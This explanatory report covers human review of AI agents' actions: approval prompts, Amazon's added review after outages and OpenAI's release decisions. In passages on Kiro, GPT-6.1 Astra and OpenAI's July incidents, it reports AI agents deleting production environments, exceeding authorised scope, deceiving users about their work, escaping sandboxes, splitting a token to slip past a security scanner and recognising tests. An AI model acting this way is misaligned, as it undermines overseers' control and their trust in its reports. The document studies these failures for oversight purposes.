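Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organising those facts around the consequence may have helped further, but with 20 people per design, the difference could be due to chance. Half the requests were malicious, so participants saw one every minute or so and had no chance to get used to approving. The experiment therefore shows that a better prompt can help an alert reviewer, but it didn't test whether the prompt keeps a reviewer alert through hundreds of harmless requests.

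The best design took about 17 seconds longer per decision than the short description, which adds up to about 28 minutes over 100 prompts. Few programmers would accept that delay for every command, but many might accept it for the two or three a day that could destroy something important.

The idea of making people stop and think is older than coding agents. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, found that design features that force people to think can reduce overreliance on AI advice. Yan cites the experiment in arguing that prompts should encourage deliberate judgement. However, these features slow users down on purpose, and adding them to every prompt would give users another reason to bypass the prompts.

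Asking users for approval at different moments could reduce the number of decisions they have to make. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user has reviewed them together, and lets the agent undo its own mistakes along the way. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden damage, the agent noticed and reversed it. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes at the end. This review resembles approving a plan, which users already seem to take seriously. However, some actions cannot wait or be reversed. For example, a user cannot recall a password that the agent has already sent to somebody else. The file system therefore still asks for approval before an agent opens sensitive files.

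### What still needs a person

In May 2026, three months before auto mode became the default, Wang and colleagues argued that humans must take part in these decisions because only the user knows what they intended, and even a perfect model cannot recover information that nobody gave it. The classifier's typical mistake, finding consent where the user gave none, supports this argument. But a prompt uses the user's knowledge only if the user reads it. Wang and colleagues also call the current prompts badly designed, and propose using automated filters to save human judgement for the cases that need it.

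Anthropic still recommends reviewing high-stakes changes to production systems by hand, even though it has just reported that people miss 86% of dangerous commands. The advice makes sense if a programmer who deliberately reviews a few changes to a familiar system is much more attentive than a tester clicking through a long session. That is plausible, but Anthropic's experiment did not test it. Users who leave auto mode for manual approval also lose the classifier, so they have to catch what it would have caught. For the most dangerous changes, requiring approval from both the classifier and the user would be safer.

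Some customers already divide the work by risk. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), written for Anthropic, describes several of them, though Anthropic presumably chose satisfied customers. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, checks each action by hand when an agent is working on live infrastructure. Evan Magnussen, at the healthcare technology company Garner Health, set auto mode not to approve emails or other messages to people.

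Messages will matter more as auto mode spreads beyond programming. By version 2.1.283 of Claude Code, auto mode had become the starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default for new sessions in most of its other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans from the following week. Anthropic said it had tested auto mode before the change, but it published results only for Claude Code.

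Those results are a weaker guide to the other apps, because nobody can unsend an email that a client has read, whereas a programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file. Approval prompts may also work better in those apps than they did for shell commands, since Yan's participants blocked more than half of the unrequested actions when the prompts described everyday consequences in plain words.

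## Amazon in 2026: adding review steps after outages

Approval prompts let people check a coding agent's actions while it works, and a second review lets them check the finished change before it goes live. This review matters for an online shop because fixing the software after a failure doesn't recover lost orders. In March 2026, after several failures of its retail site, Amazon reportedly made this review stricter for its most important systems for 90 days.

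Amazon and the press disagree about how much AI had to do with the failures. Much of the detail comes from internal documents that journalists obtained, and Amazon disputes some of the reporting.

### An agent with too much access

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, failed in one of the 39 regions of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. The Financial Times, in a report summarised by GeekWire, cited four people who said the interruption lasted 13 hours. They said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that AI tools had been involved in two outages, both "small but entirely foreseeable".

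Amazon confirmed the December interruption but blamed "misconfigured access controls", which it said could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or with manual work. It also said that no customer had asked about the interruption and that the report of a second event affecting AWS was "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event happened elsewhere in Amazon.

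AWS also told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorization before every action by default and that the engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected. It did not say whether the engineer had approved the deletion or turned the prompts off.

These accounts could both be true. Kiro may have chosen a drastic repair, and the role may have allowed Kiro to carry it out. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment, but that doesn't mean a person would have been as likely to do so. Amazon also sells Kiro to its cloud customers, so it has a reason to prefer the explanation about access.

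Amazon listed "mandatory peer review for production access" (access to live systems) among its new safeguards. The Stack pointed out that Amazon had not specified who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. Narrowing the role's permissions would prevent a repeat without taking any reviewer's time. Peer review is more useful for catching the next misconfigured role, provided the peer checks the permissions before approving.

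### The March outages

On 2 March 2026 Amazon's retail site showed customers wrong delivery times at checkout. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, reported about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, and said Amazon's AI assistant Q was partly responsible. On 5 March a six-hour outage kept shoppers from checking out, seeing prices or opening their accounts, and reportedly lost Amazon 6.3 million orders. According to the documents, someone had deployed a change to the live site without following the formal documentation and approval process.

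Amazon has not confirmed these losses, and some shoppers probably placed their orders later. It publicly attributed the larger outage to "a software code deployment" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Proceed with caution*).

Amazon's site had four high-severity incidents in one week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of Amazon's e-commerce systems, put them on the agenda of a 10 March meeting. The Financial Times obtained briefing material for that meeting, which The Decoder also describes in *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. Amazon rejected much of the resulting coverage.

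| | Reported from internal documents | Amazon's public account |
|---|---|---|
| AI's part in the outages | "Gen-AI assisted changes" were one factor in a trend of incidents since the third quarter of 2025 | Only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code |
| Approval of AI-assisted changes | Junior and mid-level engineers need a senior engineer's sign-off | Amazon introduced no new approval requirement for engineers working with AI tools |
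| The meeting on 10 March | A mandatory "deep dive" into the outages | A regular weekly operations review |

Amazon said that in the one incident involving AI, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It still called the cause unrelated to AI, because its own systems had let a user's error spread further than it should have. It added that AWS was not involved in the incidents and that the Financial Times had corrected some of its first claims. Amazon did not date the wiki incident, but it was probably the 2 March outage, in which Q reportedly played a part.

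The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amazon's denial covers outages within one week, while the briefing described a trend over several months. "AI-written code" is also a narrower category than "AI-assisted changes", which could include a change a person made by following an AI tool's bad advice. But the two sides directly contradict each other on the sign-off rule. The Financial Times, which saw two versions of the briefing, reported that someone had deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. The deletion could have been a correction or an attempt to avoid embarrassment.

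An engineer who acts on wrong advice from an AI tool may be showing automation bias, but the outdated wiki behind that advice could also have misled someone who read it directly. Skipping an approval step appears to have done far more damage than the AI tool, because according to the documents it led to the 5 March outage, which accounts for 98% of the reported lost orders.

### Ninety days of "controlled friction"

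Treadwell told staff that Amazon would introduce "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the shop. According to documents reported by NDTV, the measures applied for 90 days to about 335 "Tier-1" systems, whose failure directly affects customers. Two people had to review each change. Engineers had to record it in an internal documentation and approval tool, and an automated system checked it against Amazon's central reliability rules. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* gives the same duration and number of systems.

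Treadwell also promised more lasting safeguards, both "deterministic" and "agentic". A deterministic safeguard applies a fixed rule and gives the same result each time, while an agentic one relies on an AI agent, whose result may vary.

The reported measures covered changes to those systems whether people or AI had written them. Amazon could therefore add reviewers and still truthfully deny having a new rule specifically for AI-assisted work.

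Limiting the friction to 335 systems makes sense because a fault in checkout does far more damage than one in an internal report. The second reviewer is harder to justify, since whoever deployed the 5 March change without approval could have skipped two reviewers as easily as one. An interlock, such as deployment software that blocks any change without a recorded approval, would address that outage better. It is unclear whether Amazon's approval tool works this way.

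A second reviewer also helps only if the two reviewers assess each change separately, as nuclear plants require for independent verification. If each catches 30% of dangerous changes and they work independently, together they catch 51%, but if the second trusts the first, the total stays close to 30%.

Suppose, for illustration, that engineers change each of the 335 systems 20 times a week, and the second review takes half an hour of someone paid $100 an hour. Over 90 days, that comes to about 86,000 reviews and $4.3 million. If Amazon loses $2 of profit on each lost order, an outage like that of 5 March costs $12.6 million. The second review would then pay for itself only if it had more than a one-in-three chance of preventing such an outage in those 90 days. This estimate leaves out the delay to each change and the damage an outage does to Amazon's reputation. Blocking unapproved changes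 would cost much less, since engineers were already supposed to get approval.

If the 90 days began around the 10 March meeting, they ended in early June. Amazon does not appear to have published results or said whether it dropped, extended or replaced the measures. A fall in outages would have been weak evidence that the measures worked, because four serious incidents in a week is exceptional and the following months would probably have been quieter even without new rules. Amazon could learn more by counting the harmful changes that only the second reviewer stopped and measuring how long the review delayed harmless ones.

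### More code than reviewers can read

Before the outages, Amazon engineers had described shorter deadlines and pressure to use AI tools. Jacobs reported in *Amazon engineers say AI has turned coding into an assembly line* that some teams had shrunk by half while their expected output stayed the same. Amazon laid off about 14,000 corporate workers in October 2025 and 16,000 in January 2026. Nobody has shown that the layoffs contributed to the outages, but a smaller staff that produces the same amount of code has less time to review each change.

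The best measurements of this problem come from another company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized business software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's technology chief told engineers to use AI to double their monthly merged pull requests within a year, and they reached the target in the tenth month.

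| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

AI probably did not cause the whole increase. A study by He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with coworkers' output in the same months, and its main estimate was a gain of about 46%. The pull requests also grew larger, so the increase did not come simply from splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

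Pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer handled about twice as many on average. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many as before without comment. This pattern is consistent with approval fatigue or lack of time, but it does not prove carelessness, because some reviewers read the code carefully and approve it without comment.

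People did more reviewing than before, but the amount of code grew faster. The number of pull requests tripled, and the share that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so the number without human review grew roughly ninefold.

Human reviewers are also giving code less attention at organisations that develop AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the code repositories of 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 64% fewer comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes than on all changes in early 2024. On changes with no trace of AI, the drop was 54%. This suggests reviewers were short of time in general, although more uniform code might also need fewer comments.

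Using AI to do the reviewing creates work of its own. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 89% of developers in one group of respondents checked whether AI tools' review comments were valid. Developers who used AI for review still found it difficult to review so much code. This doesn't show that the tools fail to help, because teams with the most code to review may be the first to adopt them.

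### Is review a needless brake?

The firm that He and colleagues studied stopped having people review many changes, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise. Developers also did not become unusually likely to open a bug fix in the days after merging AI-written code. This is evidence that people don't need to read every routine change. The remaining reviews were slow, which also counts in favour of removing some reviews. AI-labelled pull requests took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than comparable ones without the label.

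The study is weaker evidence about what human review prevents. The AI reviewers may have caught what people would have caught, or the firm may have let mainly safe changes skip human review. He and colleagues also warn that these measures miss outages and code that gradually becomes harder to maintain. A reversed change counts once, whether the reversal fixed a misspelt button or a failure that lost 6.3 million orders. If 1 change in 50,000 caused a serious outage (an invented rate), the study's 196,212 pull requests would have caused about four outages. Even if less review doubled that number, the share of reversed changes would barely rise.

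Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, examined whether additional code becomes finished software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and compared each AI user with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. AI tools raised the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) by as much as 180%, but releases of finished software by only 30%.

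These two figures don't cover quite the same tools. The 180% partly reflects agents that work on their own. *AI boosts worker productivity* (Eastwood) explains that the researchers calculated no effect on releases for these agents because they cannot release software directly. Without them, commits rose by about 140%, so the gap is still large.

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by the work that people still do after the code exists, such as reviewing it and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more code is a poor replacement for that human work. A one-step version of their model, with equal weights chosen for illustration, shows how strong this limit is:

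output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 is (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. If code and human work both start at 1, so does output. Raising code to 2.4, an increase of 140%, raises output to only 1.23. Unlimited code would raise it to 1.26. If code rises to 2.4 and the capacity for human work doubles, output reaches 2.16.

So human work slows development, and reducing that delay could help more than writing more code. But that work includes testing, design and release as well as review, and the study does not separate their effects. It also cannot measure directly whether the code that people held back was any good. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose but their total use did not, and a larger share of them failed to attract even a modest audience. If much of the additional software has few users, releasing it sooner brings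 little benefit.

Human review is expensive enough that companies should reserve it for changes that could do serious damage. Amazon roughly did this when it chose 335 systems for added review. Neither study supports reviewing everything or dropping review altogether.

### What Amazon tells its engineers to aim for

Incentives affect whether people take those reviews seriously. According to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*, it emerged in May 2026 that Amazon employees had been running AI tools unnecessarily to raise their internal usage scores. On 27 October, Amazon published a revised role guideline for software engineers, along with a memo from its senior engineers. In the memo, introduced in Terkowitz's (2026) *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, the engineers told staff that it is best to measure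 long-term outcomes. They called counts of AI use, code changes and reviews "deeply flawed" and warned that turning them into targets could raise costs and make software more complex.

Judging a checkpoint by the number of reviews completed is particularly risky, because the quickest way to complete more is to approve changes without reading them. The firm in He and colleagues' study met its target for merged pull requests while its reviews became shallower, a decline the target did not reflect.

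The memo's writers admit that long-term outcomes, their preferred measure, appear late and are hard to separate from other trends. A manager who needs to judge an engineer this quarter cannot wait to see whether a careful review prevented an outage. The writers also expect the flawed counts to keep tracking useful results for some time, which gives managers a reason to keep using them.

The memo still urges engineers who have not adopted AI to do so as soon as possible. Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, had told Fortune (2026) in July that adopting AI makes checking code more important than ever, especially in regulated industries and safety-critical systems. Speed remains attractive where less is at stake. Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* that an AWS team called Velocity Labs took less than a week to go from an idea for an open-source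 AI model to publishing it.

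## OpenAI's release decisions: from shortened tests to a shelved model

Releasing a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, usually takes longer than the week Velocity Labs needed, because the developer first tests the model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut this testing from months to days for some models. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of what its testers found.

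### The checkpoints before a release

Capability tests measure what a model could do, such as break into a computer network, if somebody misused it or it acted on its own. OpenAI compares the results with thresholds in its safety rules, the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI cannot release a model that reaches the "High" threshold to customers until safeguards have reduced the risk enough. At the "Critical" threshold, the company also needs safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

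A threshold can delay a release without ruling it out. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it two days later with stronger safeguards.

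Alignment tests examine whether a model does what its developers and users intend. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model, covers tests of whether the model obeyed restrictions and whether it deceived users about its coding work. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute also tested the model. Outside testers can find faults that the company missed, but they cannot stop a release.

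OpenAI decides for itself whether a model is safe enough to release. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards. Top leadership accepts or rejects those recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Peters reported for The Verge in September 2024 that the committee could also delay a launch over safety concerns. Apart from the committee, the people who judge a model's safety work for the company that wants to sell it.

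### Shorter tests in 2025

OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests had made the shorter schedule possible. That is a good reason for part of the reduction. Testers have to run about 30,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 tasks. Software can do that in days, while a person checking 50 tasks a day would need 600 working days.

After a model misbehaved in new ways during internal use in 2026, OpenAI concluded in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. People who explore a model freely for weeks may find behaviours that the tests miss, but a schedule of a few days gives them little chance to do so.

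Also in April 2025, OpenAI updated the Preparedness Framework to say that it might "adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* reported that the company promised to make any such change cautiously and publicly. One argument for the clause is that withholding a dangerous ability that a rival already sells protects few people and loses the careful company customers. However, the clause also lets the least careful developer lower the standard for the others.

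### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

By September 2026 OpenAI had had several failures in its labs. In July, during internal hacking tests, its models escaped the systems meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company paused its largest planned training run in August. On 20 September a model in training exploited a network misconfiguration to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

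OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed to handle complex tasks with less human help in ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex. The Wall Street Journal first reported the cancellation on 28 September, and Reuters followed the same day. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, describes two main faults. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back.

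GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the Journal did not name, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reported that the model also tried to use external tools even when that could create safety risks.

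Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed the decision that day. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" or in how it described its work to users. Jain explained the decision publicly, but the news reports do not identify who made it.

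Jain also spoke of a trade-off. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard. The two changes may be related, since a model that keeps looking for ways to finish a task has more chances to try one that nobody authorised.

OpenAI cancelled the model a day before its annual developer conference, which is strong evidence that alignment tests can stop a release under production pressure. The cancellation was less disruptive than it might have been, because GPT-6 Astra had come out only 25 days earlier and customers could keep using it. Without the test results, outsiders cannot tell how far the new model fell short of the required standard, or whether the tests wrongly stopped it.

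The capability thresholds do not seem to have been decisive. GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level and gone on sale anyway, and Jain's reasons all concerned alignment.

### What changed before GPT-6.2 Astra

GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, two and a half to seven weeks after the shelved model's planned release date. OpenAI had resumed training its most capable systems only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

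OpenAI described its new safeguards the next day in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to IT之家's summary, models in training now run with restricted permissions behind several layers of isolation. A central control can stop a research job from producing further output within 35 seconds of a command. This control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it does not depend on each research team building its own off switch.

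OpenAI also asks for stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and it acknowledges that this slows releases. The evidence is supposed to develop into a safety case like those British nuclear regulators require. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on the day of the cancellation, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is the later stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and learns from a score. The proposal puts the burden of proof on those who want to proceed, as European regulators did with single-pilot flying, but OpenAI itself decides whether the evidence is sufficient.

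The new model's test results are less reassuring than the new procedures. In the newsletter review *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main findings of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). On most alignment tests the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Jain had given a similar fault as one reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Because these findings compare the new model with GPT-6 Astra, they do not show how much OpenAI improved on the version it shelved. If each model only has to come close to the one before it, the standard can slip a little with every release, as NASA's did with the O-rings.

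GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. Transformer, a publication about AI, had raised the same worry about GPT-6 Astra, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only to pass it. If a model misbehaves in 5% of ordinary tasks but recognises 80% of tests and never misbehaves in those, testers will measure a rate of 1%. If the next model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary tasks but recognises 90% of tests, they will again measure 1%. Mowshowitz therefore argues that similar scores may mean OpenAI is losing ground.

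An outside test by the start-up Gray Swan was more favourable. It looked for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a gap in the scoring instead of doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of attempts across 25 scenarios, the lowest rate of any model, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. A low rate doesn't show that a model reports its obstacles honestly, and a model can also achieve one because it knows it is being tested.

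### The cost of pausing alone

While OpenAI was repairing its procedures, its competitors released new models. Before GPT-6.2 Astra came out, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had outscored GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had outscored it on an overall index, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion at the time. The rivals might have caught up even without the pause, so nobody can say how much it hurt OpenAI.

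Anthropic has reported a similar loss. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back a model called Mythos from February to June 2026. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches article critical of the company, quotes the remark.

A company that expects its rivals to carry on has a reason to shorten its own tests, even if it would prefer that everyone tested for longer. Amodei's partial answer is what he calls a "race to the top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic also takes part in the race to build more powerful AI and so pushes others to hurry. Recruitment may also do more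 to spread practices that are easy to copy than delays that would lose a company a lead of several months.

### A shared limit

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed an industry-wide limit on how far AI may surpass human ability. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would agree on the limit and would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before going further. The limit could rise as safeguards improve, and the initial one would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. Altman and Brockman cited the ground OpenAI lost to competitors by pausing in September as a reason for common standards, under which a careful company would lose less.

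To measure how far a model has advanced, they suggested perplexity, along with other tests. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI considers it the closest thing it has to an IQ score for models. A language model reads a text and estimates the probability of each possible next token. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model was about the tokens that actually came next:

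perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of tokens, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th one. If a model gives two successive tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

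OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for this measure on 22 November and published the company's results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes an employee of the testing organisation METR who thought the measure was a better basis for a limit than computing power, because developers keep getting more out of the same amount of computing.

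Pachocki acknowledged that the numbers are hard to compare between laboratories, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They come from OpenAI's internal software, so outsiders cannot verify them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as the limit. The first is that loss is measured after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, but before reinforcement learning, which can make the model much more capable. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The capability score is Anthropic's version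 of an index that combines many tests.

| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that stopped any model with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could manipulate the measure once it became a target. Without a common test text, for example, a company could choose one on which its models look less advanced. His third is that a limit on pretraining would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, where faulty scoring can teach a model reward hacking. In Anthropic's recent tests, its larger pretrained models had lower scores for misaligned behaviour, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that the models' growing awareness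 of being tested complicates this comparison.

The table is a convincing argument against relying on loss alone, but OpenAI never proposed that. Loss is also useful because, as Kaplan notes, it can forecast how strong a model will be. A limit based on loss could therefore take effect before reinforcement learning begins, unlike one based on capability tests of the finished model.

Kaplan would combine tests of finished models with direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring. He would also track how much AI speeds up AI research and place outside auditors inside the companies. Each company would gain from a limit that stopped its rival first, which is a reason to let someone outside the companies choose the final measures.

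### Outside auditors

On 29 September 2026 AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments with President Trump. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before they have standards to check against.

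OpenAI had already signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November and linked them to the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will review the company's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. OpenAI signed the agreements a day before it released GPT-6.2 Astra, too late for the assessments to influence the release.

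According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. However, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

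Altman had promised in September that outside evaluators would get the same access as employees. But they have no access to Slack, the company's internal messaging system, and none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide problems. They have a dispute with their former employer, but the limits on access support their point.

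The most serious gap is the lack of a check on whether OpenAI follows its rules. When California sued OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. The cancelled release is evidence against the claim about culture, but an auditor with access to the company's messages and release records would have much better evidence than either side has made public.

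### Is an unreleased model safe?

A company that cancels a model's release may still use the model internally. On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

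OpenAI's experience supports Anthropic's position. Its July report describes a model designed to work alone for long periods and available only to OpenAI staff. In one test, the model was instructed to post its results only to Slack, but it instead followed the instructions of the public project it was working on, which called for results on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results publicly.

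In another case, the model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions when a security scanner detected an access token, a kind of password, and blocked the attempt. The model split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them while its program ran. It openly explained that it did this to get past the scanner. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so OpenAI added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session.

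The July case also shows an advantage of limited internal use, since a public release would have exposed many more people before anyone found the problem. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and replayed some of the old situations with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. After access resumed, it saw no serious evasion for several weeks. Internal use can therefore be a good first step in a staged release, but it needs its own checkpoint before it begins, because employees may give models access to company code, infrastructure and the wider internet.

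A company can also use an unreleased model to build a more powerful one. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable, but it exempts work on safety, security and alignment. It also postponed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one.

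Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the dates or check which work the company counts as safety research. Outsiders can't see an internal pause the way they can notice a missing product. Auditors with access to computing logs could check the dates fairly easily, but they would still have to use judgement to separate safety research from other research.

### What delay withholds

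A withheld model cannot help anyone outside the company. OpenAI argues in its policy paper on cybersecurity that advanced AI gives defenders a temporary advantage because it can find and repair weaknesses on a previously impossible scale. If attackers will soon have similar models, each month of delay leaves defenders less time for repairs. But this is a stronger argument for giving trusted defenders early access than for releasing the model to everyone at once, which would also help attackers.

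Delay could also send customers to less careful developers. In Gray Swan's test, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 cheated on the scoring in 50.9% of attempts and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A customer who tired of waiting and switched to either might end up with a less trustworthy model than GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had held back. The comparison is rough, because Gray Swan tested only 25 scenarios for this behaviour and some of GPT-6.1 Astra's faults were of a different kind. Switching was also less of a concern in September, because customers who stayed with OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra.

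Many people who oppose a slowdown worry most about China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American developers and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them closely. They do this partly through distillation, which means training their own models on the output of American models. If US companies held each model back for another six months, Chinese developers would also have to wait about six months longer for it. ChinaTalk therefore expects the American lead to survive a release delay and perhaps grow.

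The estimate depends on how much Chinese progress comes from following American companies, which is hard to measure, and stolen secrets could still reach China before a release. It also holds only if American companies keep building more powerful models while they hold back the finished ones. Developers would then be the only users of the models that make up the lead, so the delay would do nothing to prevent accidents like the one at Hugging Face.
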